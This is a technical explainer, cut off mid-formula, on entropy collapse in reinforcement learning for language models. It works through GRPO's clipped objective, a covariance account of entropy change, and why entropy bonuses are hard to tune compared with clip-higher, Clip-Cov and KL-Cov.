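# Clip-higher, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov as alternatives to entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning for language models

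## What is policy entropy, and what does it mean for it to collapse?

Policy entropy measures how uncertain a language model is about the next token it will write. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, receives scores for them, and shifts towards the answers that scored well. In many runs its entropy falls to nearly zero, with much of the drop in the first few hundred steps. Researchers call this fall entropy collapse. The model then gives much the same answer every time, and its accuracy tends to level off at around the same point. The older remedy adds an entropy bonus to the training objective. Since 2025, several groups have proposed methods that change the update rule instead, such as clip-higher, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov.

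### A language model as a policy

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position, it uses the prompt and the text generated so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then draws the next token from that distribution. In reinforcement learning terms, the prompt and the text so far are the state $s$, the next token is the action $a$, and the language model, with weights $\theta$, is the policy $\pi_\theta$, the rule that turns a state into probabilities over actions.

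Its entropy at a given state is

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta \mid s) = -\sum_{a} \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Natural logarithms give the result in nats. Suppose only three tokens have any real chance of coming next. If their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.03 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three options. If they are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, it is 0.39. A model that is certain of the next token has an entropy of zero there, and one that spread its bets evenly over 150,000 tokens would have 11.9.

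Real models are near the bottom of that range even before any reinforcement learning, because the preceding words usually leave little doubt about what comes next. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that the top token of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, already had a probability of at least 0.99 at 63% of positions. Most of the uncertainty therefore lies in a minority of positions, where the text could plausibly go more than one way.

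To follow a training run, engineers need a single number. Park and colleagues take the entropy at every position of a response, average over the response, and then average over the $N$ responses in a batch:

$$\hat{\mathcal{H}}(\pi_\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta \mid s^i_t),$$

where $T_i$ is the length of response $i$. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, use essentially the same average. It covers only text that the model itself writes, and a short response weighs as much in it as a long one.

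### One prompt under GRPO

*Tulu 3* (2024) named this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Earlier methods scored responses with a second model, trained to imitate human preferences. RLVR instead uses a program that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero for anything else. This suits mathematics and coding, where a program can compare a final number or run a test. The program usually checks only the outcome, so a response that reaches the right number by bad reasoning earns the full reward.

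Most of the work on entropy collapse uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an extra network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO replaces that network's estimate with the average reward of several responses sampled for the same prompt.

Take a maths problem to which the model writes eight responses, two of them correct. The rewards are 1, 1 and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The advantage of response $i$ is its reward $R_i$ measured against the group,

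$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

which comes to +1.73 for each correct response and −0.58 for each wrong one. The exact values depend, as *OR Else* (2026) points out, on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight inside it gives +1.62 and −0.54. The coding of the reward makes no difference: *DAPO* (2025), the paper behind clip-higher, scores wrong answers −1 instead of 0, and the normalisation returns the same advantages. Rarity does make a difference. Had only one response of the eight been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65.

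GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, that of the response as a whole. It cannot identify which step made a correct response correct, so it raises the probability of all the response's tokens, including filler and any mistakes that happened to cancel out.

### The clipped objective

Sampling responses is slow, so trainers usually get several updates from each batch by splitting it into mini-batches and changing the weights after each one. After the first change, the remaining responses come from a slightly older model than the one being trained, and updates on them are called off-policy. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most of these algorithms are derived assuming that samples come from the current model, but run slightly off-policy in practice.

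GRPO keeps track of the drift with a probability ratio for every token,

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y^i_t \mid x, y^i_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^i_t \mid x, y^i_{<t})}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^i_t$ is the token at position $t$ of response $i$, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the response. A ratio of 1.1 means that the token has become 10% more probable since then. The objective, which training maximises, stops rewarding changes once this ratio has moved too far. With separate lower and upper limits, and in the form that DAPO uses, it is

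$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}_i\Big)\right].$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the limits with the nearest limit. PPO and the original GRPO set both $\varepsilon$ values to the same number, commonly 0.2. The original GRPO objective also penalizes divergence from a fixed reference model, a term that DAPO and many later recipes leave out.

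Some arithmetic shows what the minimum does. Let a token from one of the correct responses have a ratio of 1.3. The unclipped product is 1.3 × 1.73 = 2.25 and the clipped one is 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08. The minimum picks 2.08, and that number stays the same however the weights change the token's probability nearby. Its gradient is zero, so the token adds nothing to the update. For a token from a wrong response with a ratio of 0.7, the products are −0.41 and −0.46, the minimum is again the clipped one, and again the gradient vanishes. In full:

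| Advantage | Probability ratio | Effect of the token on the update |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ | Raises its probability |
| Positive | Above $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ | None (clip-high) |
| Negative | Above $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ | Lowers its probability |
| Negative | Below $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ | None (clip-low) |

The clip blocks a token's gradient only when its ratio has already passed the limit in the direction the advantage favours. A token from a correct response whose ratio has fallen to 0.7 keeps its gradient, so its probability can rise again. Clip-high, the event in the second row of the table, is different from clip-higher, the DAPO setting that raises the upper limit and so makes that event rarer.

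Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling. The current model and the sampling model are still the same, so every ratio is exactly 1, which lies inside any pair of limits. The gradient reduces to the advantage times the gradient of the token's log-probability, which is the plain policy gradient that reinforcement learning has used since the 1990s. A run that makes only one update per batch, as in the DeepSeekMath experiments, therefore never clips, and its choice of $\varepsilon$ is irrelevant.

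### A measured collapse

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model already specialised in mathematics, on about 17,000 problems. Each batch had 256 prompts with 16 responses to each, and both clipping limits were set to 0.2. Before training, the model's responses to a sample of 1,000 training prompts had an average entropy of 0.3657 nats per token. After GRPO with four updates per batch, the average had fallen to 0.0179.

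A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 has an entropy of about 0.37 nats. For the entropy to fall to 0.018, the probabilities have to be roughly 0.997 and 0.003. These entropies are averages, and a trained model may still be uncertain at a few positions, but there are fewer of them. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, the share of positions where the top token had a probability of at least 0.99 rose from 63% to 86% over 360 training steps.

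Jin and colleagues repeated the run with fewer updates per batch. Entropy ended at 0.023 nats with two updates and 0.118 with one. Clipping has no effect when there is only one update, yet entropy still fell by two thirds, so clipping cannot be the whole cause. Ordinary updates towards correct answers lower entropy by themselves, which Cui and colleagues explain through a covariance between tokens' log-probabilities and their advantages. Reusing samples makes the fall steeper. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about repeated updates.

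Cui and colleagues saw the same pattern across 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, which they trained without any measures to preserve entropy. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. They do not call the pattern universal, since other groups saw entropy behave differently with other starting models or with training data that the model did not generate.

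### Why lost exploration might stall learning

GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model samples. Suppose the model finds a certain solution to a problem in 5% of its attempts. About a third of groups of eight responses will then contain that solution, and it will receive a large positive advantage each time. If training on other problems makes the model more deterministic and the rate falls to 0.5%, only about 4% of groups will contain the solution. A near-deterministic model has stopped exploring in the sense that it rarely samples such solutions and so has few chances to learn them.

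Sameness within a group also directly removes the training signal. If all eight responses earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes no gradient. *DAPO* reports this pattern in early GRPO runs, where entropy fell quickly and some groups contained nearly identical responses. *STARE* (2026) describes the same sequence and concludes that it limits how many training steps are useful.

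The argument is plausible, but a plateau in accuracy that coincides with low entropy is weak evidence for it. A model that has mastered a problem also gives eight correct answers, which provide no gradient, and that is a desirable outcome. Park and colleagues describe a continuing debate over whether collapse is an unavoidable by-product of better performance.

### Two ways of counting correct answers

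Part of the disagreement comes from looking at different scores. Mean@k, which some papers write as avg@k, is the average accuracy over $k$ sampled responses per problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of $k$ responses solves. A model that solves every problem half of the time has the same expected mean@8, 50%, as a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. However, the first model has a pass@8 of 99.6%, while the second has a pass@8 of 50%.

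Counting successes in exactly $k$ samples gives a noisy estimate of pass@k, so evaluators often draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random subset of $k$ contains at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

For the problem above, with two correct responses out of eight, pass@4 is 0.79. Pass@1 is 0.25, the same as the mean.

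Researchers treat pass@k at large $k$ as a sign of the range of solutions a model can still reach, and it can fall while the mean rises. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a mean@64 of 43.8% and a pass@64 of 95.6% before training. After the four-update run by Jin and colleagues, the mean had risen to 72.1% and pass@64 had fallen to 90.8%. The model answered correctly far more often, but the number of problems it solved at least once in 64 tries fell from 478 to 454.

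### Token entropy and response entropy

The entropy that training systems log is an average per token. It is easy to take it for the variety of the model's answers, which is a different quantity: the entropy over complete responses $y$,

$$\mathcal{H}_{\text{response}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, stress the distinction between response entropy and token entropy. By the chain rule of probability, response entropy is the expected sum of the token entropies along a response. The logged number is that sum divided by the response's length. Dividing by length keeps the number from rising merely because responses get longer, but two models with equal token entropy can then differ widely in how varied their responses are.

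At 0.018 nats per token, a response of 1,000 tokens still has about 18 nats in total, the same as an even choice among about 66 million texts. A collapsed model can therefore still produce many different responses, but most of them may be one solution in slightly different words, and neither kind of entropy distinguishes rewording from a new idea. Yu and colleagues add that a fall in the logged entropy might reflect fewer wrong attempts, more uniform phrasing, or the loss of distinct correct methods, and only the last of these is clearly harmful. The logged entropy does track surface variety well. Jin and colleagues found that its rank correlation with the share of distinct word sequences in the model's responses averaged 0.88 over four training settings.

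If entropy falls too far, an engineer can add an entropy bonus $\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta)$ to the objective $\mathcal{J}(\theta)$. This rewards the model for being uncertain as well as for being right, and the engineer has to choose the weight $\alpha$ given to uncertainty. Another option is to change the update without rewarding entropy directly. Clip-higher raises the upper clipping threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$, typically from 0.2 to 0.28, so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens in correct responses can increase more. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov leave most tokens alone and restrain the small number whose updates they estimate would lower entropy most.

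## Which updates lower entropy?

Rewarding a correct answer can make a model more or less certain, depending on how likely the model already was to give that answer. If the model already gave it most of the time, the reward concentrates the probabilities further and entropy falls. If the answer was rare, the reward shifts probability away from the model's usual choice and entropy rises. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov are based on a formula for this effect, which can be derived with a short calculation.

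### From logits to a covariance

At each position, the last layer of a language model gives every token $a$ a score $z_a$, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

Raising one logit makes that token more probable and takes the difference from the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities. As a derivative,

$$\frac{\partial \pi(b)}{\partial z_a} = \pi(b)\big(\mathbf{1}[a=b] - \pi(a)\big),$$

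where $\mathbf{1}[a=b]$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. Applying the product rule to the entropy $\mathcal{H} = -\sum_b \pi(b)\log\pi(b)$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{H}}{\partial z_a} = -\sum_b \frac{\partial \pi(b)}{\partial z_a}\big(\log \pi(b) + 1\big).$$

The "+1" drops out, because probabilities always sum to one and their changes therefore sum to zero. Substituting the softmax derivative into what remains gives

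$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{H}}{\partial z_a} = -\pi(a)\big(\log\pi(a) + \mathcal{H}\big).$$

A training update changes every logit by some amount $\Delta z_a$. If the changes are small, the change in entropy is approximately the sum of each slope times each change:

$$\Delta\mathcal{H} \approx -\sum_a \pi(a)\big(\log\pi(a) + \mathcal{H}\big)\Delta z_a = -\text{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\, \Delta z_a\big).$$

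The last step works because $-\mathcal{H}$ is the average log-probability. The bracket is therefore a token's log-probability minus the average, and the probability-weighted average of that difference times $\Delta z_a$ is a covariance. Entropy falls when an update mostly raises the logits of tokens that were already probable. Jiacai Liu gave this argument in a 2025 post on the Chinese site Zhihu, and Cui and colleagues adapted the proof in May 2025.

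### Bringing in the advantage

The formula does not yet mention rewards. To bring them in, one needs to know how a training method moves the logits. Under the plain policy gradient, a token's logit rises when the model samples that token and the advantage is positive, and it falls when the model samples a different token with a positive advantage. Averaged over samples, the change is $\eta\,\pi(a)A(a)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and the advantages $A$ average to zero over the model's own distribution. Cui and colleagues put this into the covariance and obtained

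$$\Delta\mathcal{H} \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\, \pi(a)A(a)\big).$$

Liu had worked out the case of the natural policy gradient, a variant that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's distribution instead of its weights. The factor $\pi(a)$ then disappears from the logit change, which leaves

$$\Delta\mathcal{H} \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\, A(a)\big).$$

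Language model trainers rarely use the natural gradient, because it requires second-order optimisation, which takes a lot of computation. Cui and colleagues still base their two methods on this simpler formula, arguing that PPO also limits how far each update can move the model's distribution.

### An example with three tokens

Take a position with three possible tokens, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.80 nats. Let the right token earn a reward of 1 and the others 0. If the common token is right, the average reward is 0.7 and the advantages are 0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. If the rarest token is right, they are −0.1, −0.1 and 0.9. Each token contributes its probability times its centred log-probability times its advantage:

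| Probability | Log-probability minus average | Contribution if the common token is right | Contribution if the rarest token is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.445 | 0.093 | −0.031 |
| 0.2 | −0.808 | 0.113 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | −1.501 | 0.105 | −0.135 |
| Covariance | | 0.31 | −0.15 |

Under the natural gradient, entropy therefore changes by about −0.31 times the step size in the first case and about +0.15 times in the second. The approximation is good for moderately small steps. With a step size of 0.1 when the common token is right, the formula predicts a fall of 0.0312 nats, and recomputing the probabilities gives a fall of 0.0315.

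About 70% of the fall in entropy in the first case comes from the two unlikely tokens, which the update makes even less likely. Under the plain policy gradient, entropy changes by −0.10 times the step size in the first case and +0.03 times the step size in the second. The extra factor of $\pi(a)$ in this gradient shrinks both changes, but it shrinks the contributions of rare tokens most. The fall is now three times as large as the rise, compared with twice as large under the natural gradient.

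### Common and rare tokens, rewarded and penalised

For a single token there are four combinations. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, gave them the names in this table:

| | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Common token | Entropy falls (exploitation) | Entropy rises (error correction) |
| Rare token | Entropy rises (exploration) | Entropy falls (suppression) |

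They also intervened on the tokens in each cell separately during training, and entropy moved as the table predicts.

A token is "common" here if its probability is above $e^{-\mathcal{H}}$, and rare if it is below. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that raising one token's logit alone lowers entropy if the token is common and raises entropy if it is rare. This follows from the slope derived above, which changes sign where $\log\pi(a) = -\mathcal{H}$. In the three-token example, the boundary is 0.45. It is close to 0.1 at a position with ten almost equally likely tokens, and 0.95 where one token has a probability of 0.99 and another has the remaining 0.01. A token with a probability of 0.3 can therefore be common at one position and rare at another.

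A real update on one sampled token also lowers the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, which somewhat shifts the boundary between updates that raise entropy and updates that lower it. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives the entropy change from a sampled update as the advantage multiplied by a quantity that depends only on the token and its position. This quantity therefore determines whether rewarding the token would raise or lower entropy, before the answer is graded. To first order, reversing the sign of the advantage reverses the entropy change and leaves its size the same.

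Changes in entropy come mainly from the minority of positions where the model is not nearly certain which token to choose. In the estimate by Hao and colleagues, the size of a token's effect includes the factor $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is close to zero for a token that the model is nearly certain to choose. With equal advantages and equal sampling weights, the 0.7 token in the example has about 200 times the effect of the 0.99 token at the two-token position.

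### Why a pretrained model tends to lose entropy

Two of the four combinations raise entropy, and they would cancel the other two if a token's probability were unrelated to whether it was right. Suppose the three-token position comes up many times and each token is right a third of the time. The entropy changes are −0.31, +0.16 and +0.15 times the step size, which average to exactly zero.

Pretraining makes this unlikely because it teaches the model to give higher probabilities to better continuations. If the model is well calibrated, each token's probability is about how often that token is right, so the common token is right 70% of the time. Entropy then falls on average, by 0.17 times the step size, because the model's usual choices are usually good.

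Measurements support this account. Jin and colleagues found that even before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave its correct responses higher average log-probabilities per token than its incorrect ones. Cui and colleagues tracked the covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on fresh samples only, treating each whole response as a single action. The covariance was large at the start, when entropy was falling fast, then settled at a lower but still positive level while entropy kept falling slowly. It was higher on easy prompts than on hard ones, where a probable response is less likely to be correct.

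This explains why entropy fell by two thirds even in the run with one update per batch. Petrenko and colleagues also expect entropy to fall when the base model is already calibrated to the reward, even if training never reuses samples.

Entropy falls when common tokens are rewarded or rare tokens are penalised. Because a log-probability can't exceed zero, it can be far below the average but not far above it. Rewarded common tokens therefore lower entropy through many small contributions, while a few penalised rare tokens can each make a large one. Yu and colleagues studied tokens with positive covariance in models that had finished GRPO training. In correct responses, the top 1% of these tokens accounted for about 10% of the total covariance. In wrong responses, the top 1% accounted for 83% in a model with 3 billion parameters and 92% in one with 7 billion. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov rely on this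 kind of concentration because they restrain only the tokens with the highest scores.

### How well the formula predicts real training

Yu and colleagues also ran the most direct test of the covariance formula. They trained two Qwen2.5 models with each of six objectives. After excluding one failed run, they had 11 runs and 44 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, they measured the change in logits, computed the covariance over the full vocabulary, and compared the predicted entropy change with the actual one. The formula predicted the right direction for 42 of the 44 pairs. Across all pairs, the predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.937, a slope of 0.993 and a median relative error of 12.7%. This is a close fit for a small-step approximation applied to checkpoints many updates apart, but the test covers only one model family and one random seed.

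However, the test uses logit changes measured after the update. It confirms that entropy depends on the logits as derived, but not that the advantages predict the logit changes. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov rely on that prediction because they must choose tokens before the update.

The evidence for the second link is much weaker. Jin and colleagues recorded both advantage-based covariances during training in five settings and found that their rank correlations with the measured entropy changes were generally small. This seems to conflict with the close match that Cui and colleagues reported, but they compared two curves by eye, and curves can share a long-run trend even when their step-to-step movements have little in common.

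Hao and colleagues tested the estimate on single tokens, which is closest to how Clip-Cov uses it. In three models, its correlation with the true entropy change was between about 0 and 0.05. They attribute the weak correlation to an assumption that entropy is uniform across the prompts in a batch. The derivation compares each log-probability with the average for its own position, but the score Cui and colleagues use in practice compares it with the average for the whole batch.

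The difference can reverse the score's sign. If one token has a probability of 0.4 and six others have 0.1 each, the boundary between rare and common tokens at this position is 0.17, so the first token is common and rewarding it lowers entropy. But in a batch with an average entropy of 0.37 nats, the average log-probability corresponds to a probability of about 0.69, so the same token counts as rare in the score, and rewarding it counts as raising entropy.

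Hao and colleagues' own estimate uses the entropy at each position and reaches correlations of 0.39 to 0.42 and rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.72. This is a large improvement, but even a correlation of 0.42 leaves more than 80% of the variance unexplained.

One likely reason is that all these formulas treat each logit as a separate number that training can adjust on its own. In a real network, every logit depends on the same weights. Petrenko and colleagues give a more general formula,

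$$\Delta\mathcal{H} \approx -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a,a'\sim\pi}\Big[A(a)\,L(a')\,u(a)^{\top}u(a')\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $L(a')$ is the centred log-probability of token $a'$, and $u(a)$ is the gradient of $\log\pi(a)$ with respect to the model's weights. The inner product $u(a)^{\top}u(a')$ measures how much an update aimed at token $a$ also moves token $a'$. If "large" and "big" have similar gradients, rewarding one raises the probability of the other. When the inner products between different tokens are zero, the formula reduces to the policy-gradient covariance, up to a constant factor.

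Even the general version describes an update from a single position, while a real batch contains many positions whose updates all change the same weights. Jin and colleagues suggest that the correlations are also weak because the theory assumes plain gradient steps, while trainers normally use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight according to that weight's past gradients.

### Training on only one sign of advantage

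Jin and colleagues also approached the question by experiment. They repeated their GRPO training with four updates per batch, once using only tokens with advantages of at least zero and once using only tokens with advantages of at most zero. They then did the same with a second model. The table gives the final entropy in nats per token:

| Tokens used | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
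| All | 0.018 | 0.038 |
| Advantage at least zero | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| Advantage at most zero | 0.88 | 2.18 |

The Qwen model's entropy had started at 0.37 nats, so training on penalties alone more than doubled it. Training on rewards alone collapsed it slightly further than ordinary GRPO did. Hao and colleagues saw the same contrast in the same kind of comparison. Jin and colleagues conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main drivers of entropy collapse. They reason that the model samples common tokens most often, so rewards mostly strengthen those tokens and penalties mostly weaken them.

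The result is clear, but this explanation is incomplete because frequent sampling alone does not concentrate the distribution. In the three-token example, suppose every sampled token receives the same reward. The common token's logit rises by 0.3 units when it is sampled, which happens 70% of the time, and falls by 0.7 units the other 30% of the time. These changes cancel on average.

The covariance formula does not predict the contrast either. The rewards in the rewards-only and penalties-only schemes differ by a constant, and adding a constant to every advantage leaves the covariance unchanged. If the common token is right, both schemes should therefore lower entropy by the same amount, so something outside the formula must explain the difference between the two runs. Clipping is one candidate. With four updates per batch, it blocks some increases in the probability of rare tokens in the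 rewards-only run and some decreases in the penalties-only run.

Training the Qwen model on rewards alone or penalties alone gave lower average accuracy than ordinary GRPO. Over five mathematics benchmarks, its mean@64 was 45.0% with ordinary GRPO, 42.3% with rewards alone and 42.7% with penalties alone. Pass@64 was 71.3%, 67.7% and 73.5% respectively. For the Llama model, penalties alone led to a larger drop in mean@64, from 21.4% with ordinary GRPO to 17.1%.

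## How does an entropy bonus work, and why is it hard to tune?

The entropy bonus predates its use with language models. A3C, a 2016 method for training agents to play Atari games, used one to keep the agent from settling on a poor strategy too early, and the 2017 PPO paper included one as an optional term. Maximum-entropy methods such as soft actor-critic (2018) count entropy as part of the reward at every step, so the agent also learns to reach situations where it will have several good options. Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes entropy regularization as a recurring mechanism whose meaning changes from one setting to the next. Moving from games to language greatly increases the number of choices at each step, from at most 18 actions in Atari to about 150,000 tokens.

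### The push on each logit

With a bonus, the objective becomes

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{bonus}}(\theta) = \mathcal{J}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta),$$

where $\alpha$ is the coefficient. The slope of entropy with respect to a logit, derived above, gives the effect on each token. In one step of size $\eta$, the bonus changes the logit of token $a$ by

$$-\eta\,\alpha\,\pi(a)\,L(a), \qquad L(a) = \log\pi(a) + \mathcal{H}.$$

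Here $L(a)$ is the centred log-probability, which is positive for common tokens and negative for rare ones. At the position with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the changes are −0.31, +0.16 and +0.15 times $\eta\alpha$, regardless of which token is right.

The plain policy gradient changes the same logit by $\eta\,\pi(a)A(a)$ on average, so the two together give

$$\Delta z_a = \eta\,\pi(a)\big[A(a) - \alpha L(a)\big].$$

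A bonus therefore has the same effect as lowering the advantage of common tokens and raising that of rare ones.

This also shows how large the coefficient has to be. Putting the corrected advantage into the simpler, natural-gradient version of the covariance formula gives

$$\Delta\mathcal{H} \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}(\log\pi, A) + \eta\,\alpha\,\text{Var}(\log\pi).$$

Entropy stays level when $\alpha$ equals the covariance divided by the variance. In the three-token example, this value is 0.63 if the common token is always right and 0.35 if the model is well calibrated. If the rarest token is always right, it is −0.30, because entropy would rise without any bonus. Coefficients in real training are hundreds of times smaller, since most tokens in a long response hardly affect whether it is correct.

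The balancing value of the coefficient depends on the model, the data and the scale of the advantages, and it shifts during training as the covariance and variance change. Petrenko and colleagues object to a fixed coefficient because it does not account for how entropy evolves. At any stage, entropy keeps falling if the coefficient is too small and keeps rising if it is too large.

### A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens

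A uniform distribution over 150,000 tokens has an entropy of 11.9 nats, while a working model such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B starts reinforcement learning at about 0.37 nats. Nearly all the entropy that a bonus could add would make the model produce gibberish. In contrast, an Atari agent that picks among 18 actions uniformly at random has an entropy of 2.9 nats and still makes legal moves.

The bonus also rewards scattering probability over nonsensical tokens more than moving it to a sensible alternative. Suppose one token has all the probability at some position and an update moves 1% of it elsewhere. If the whole 1% goes to one sensible alternative, entropy rises to 0.056 nats. If it is spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, where almost no token makes sense in context, entropy rises to 0.175 nats, three times as much. Even at a rate of one nonsensical token per thousand, 63% of 1,000-token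 responses would contain at least one.

Rewards work against this, because nonsense makes correct answers less likely. Maximum-entropy theory gives the distribution that best trades reward against entropy at a single position:

$$\pi(a) \propto e^{Q(a)/\alpha},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the chance that the response ends up correct after token $a$. Suppose that one token makes sense and each of the others lowers this chance by $\delta$. To keep the combined probability of all the others below 1%, $\delta$ must be at least 16.5 times $\alpha$. With a coefficient of 0.001, a single stray token would have to cost 1.7 percentage points of accuracy. With 0.005, it would have to cost 8.3 points. Reasoning models often recover from a stray token, so the true cost may well be lower.

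This calculation ignores GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and it describes where training would end up, which may be far from its state after a few thousand steps. The push on a token is proportional to its probability, so very rare tokens become more likely only slowly at first. But if noise becomes common enough that every response in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and only the bonus still influences the update from those responses, which is one way entropy can start to grow uncontrollably.

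### One coefficient, two datasets

*Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, compares two training runs of a 3-billion-parameter model that used the same bonus coefficient but different data. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the model trained on mathematics alone, but rose uncontrollably when it trained on a mixture of mathematics and code.

They also trained on both datasets with a higher upper clip limit instead of an entropy bonus. Entropy then held up on mathematics and declined on the mixture. They considered the decline healthy because the model could exploit what it had learned. They dropped the bonus and relied on the higher clip limit.

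The balance between covariance and variance may explain this, although *Magistral* does not test the explanation. Adding code may have weakened the link between a token's probability and its advantage, or given the model more positions with several plausible tokens. Either change would lower the coefficient needed to keep entropy constant, so a value that was too small for mathematics alone could be too large for the mixture.

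The comparison covers one small model and one coefficient, and it plots entropy rather than accuracy. The clip limit also needed careful tuning, which the researchers called crucial. They moved it between 0.26 and 0.28 during the main run to keep entropy stable. They used 0.3 for a smaller model, which started with far lower entropy because it had first been trained on the larger model's responses.

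### Searching for a coefficient

Cui and colleagues tried different coefficients and found the bonus ineffective. *Rediscovering Entropy Regularization* (2025) cites their work to show that small coefficients fail to prevent entropy collapse and large ones can make entropy explode, a pattern other groups have also seen. It adds that a slight change of base model or dataset can make a helpful tuned coefficient harmful, and that many recent training recipes, including DAPO, omit the bonus because of this sensitivity.

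Researchers who do use an entropy bonus choose different coefficients. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) sets the coefficient to 0.001 for its comparison runs. Gu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR*, chose 0.002 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 0.005 for Qwen3-4B. They looked for values that visibly raised entropy and improved accuracy without destabilising training.

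They also tested whether the extra entropy was useful. The baseline was REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, with an advantage of +1 for every correct response and −1 for every wrong one. Adding a bonus raised entropy, but the share of prompts on which every sampled response failed stayed close to the baseline, so the added uncertainty did not help the model solve problems it had failed before.

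Gu and colleagues found that a different change did help. They gave correct responses the advantage they would have under GRPO, $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is the share of the group's responses that are correct, and kept the advantage of wrong responses at −1. This also raised entropy, but it reduced the share of prompts with no correct response and gave higher accuracy than the bonus. Two runs can therefore both raise entropy but differ in whether the model finds new solutions.

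A bonus can still help. When Gu and colleagues added one to GRPO on Qwen3-4B, average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 56.5% to 57.5%. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* is an attempt to explain an earlier finding that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on an entropy term alone, with no reward for correct answers, improved its MATH500 score by 27.4%. A higher score after training with a bonus therefore does not prove that the model explored and found better solutions.

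### Which positions should be uncertain?

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, argue that a bonus raises entropy in the wrong places. They had Qwen3-8B answer problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and measured the entropy at more than a million positions. Entropy was below 0.01 nats at about half of the positions and above 0.672 at only 20%. The most uncertain positions often held words that can change the direction of an argument, such as "however", "since" and "suppose", while the most certain held word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas.

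They then changed the sampling temperature, which flattens or sharpens the distribution the model samples from. Raising it only at the uncertain positions gave much better results than raising it only at the others, which could make the output nonsensical. They conclude from this that a bonus applied at every position is a poor fit for language. They argue that clip-higher should suit it better because a looser upper limit affects tokens with high probability ratios, which tend to be at uncertain positions.

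This evidence is indirect. The temperature test used a finished model, and the training runs in the paper had no entropy bonus, so it never compares the two methods in training. A bonus is also less uniform than a change of temperature. At a position with two possible tokens, it pushes the more likely token's logit down by

$$\eta\,\alpha\,p(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

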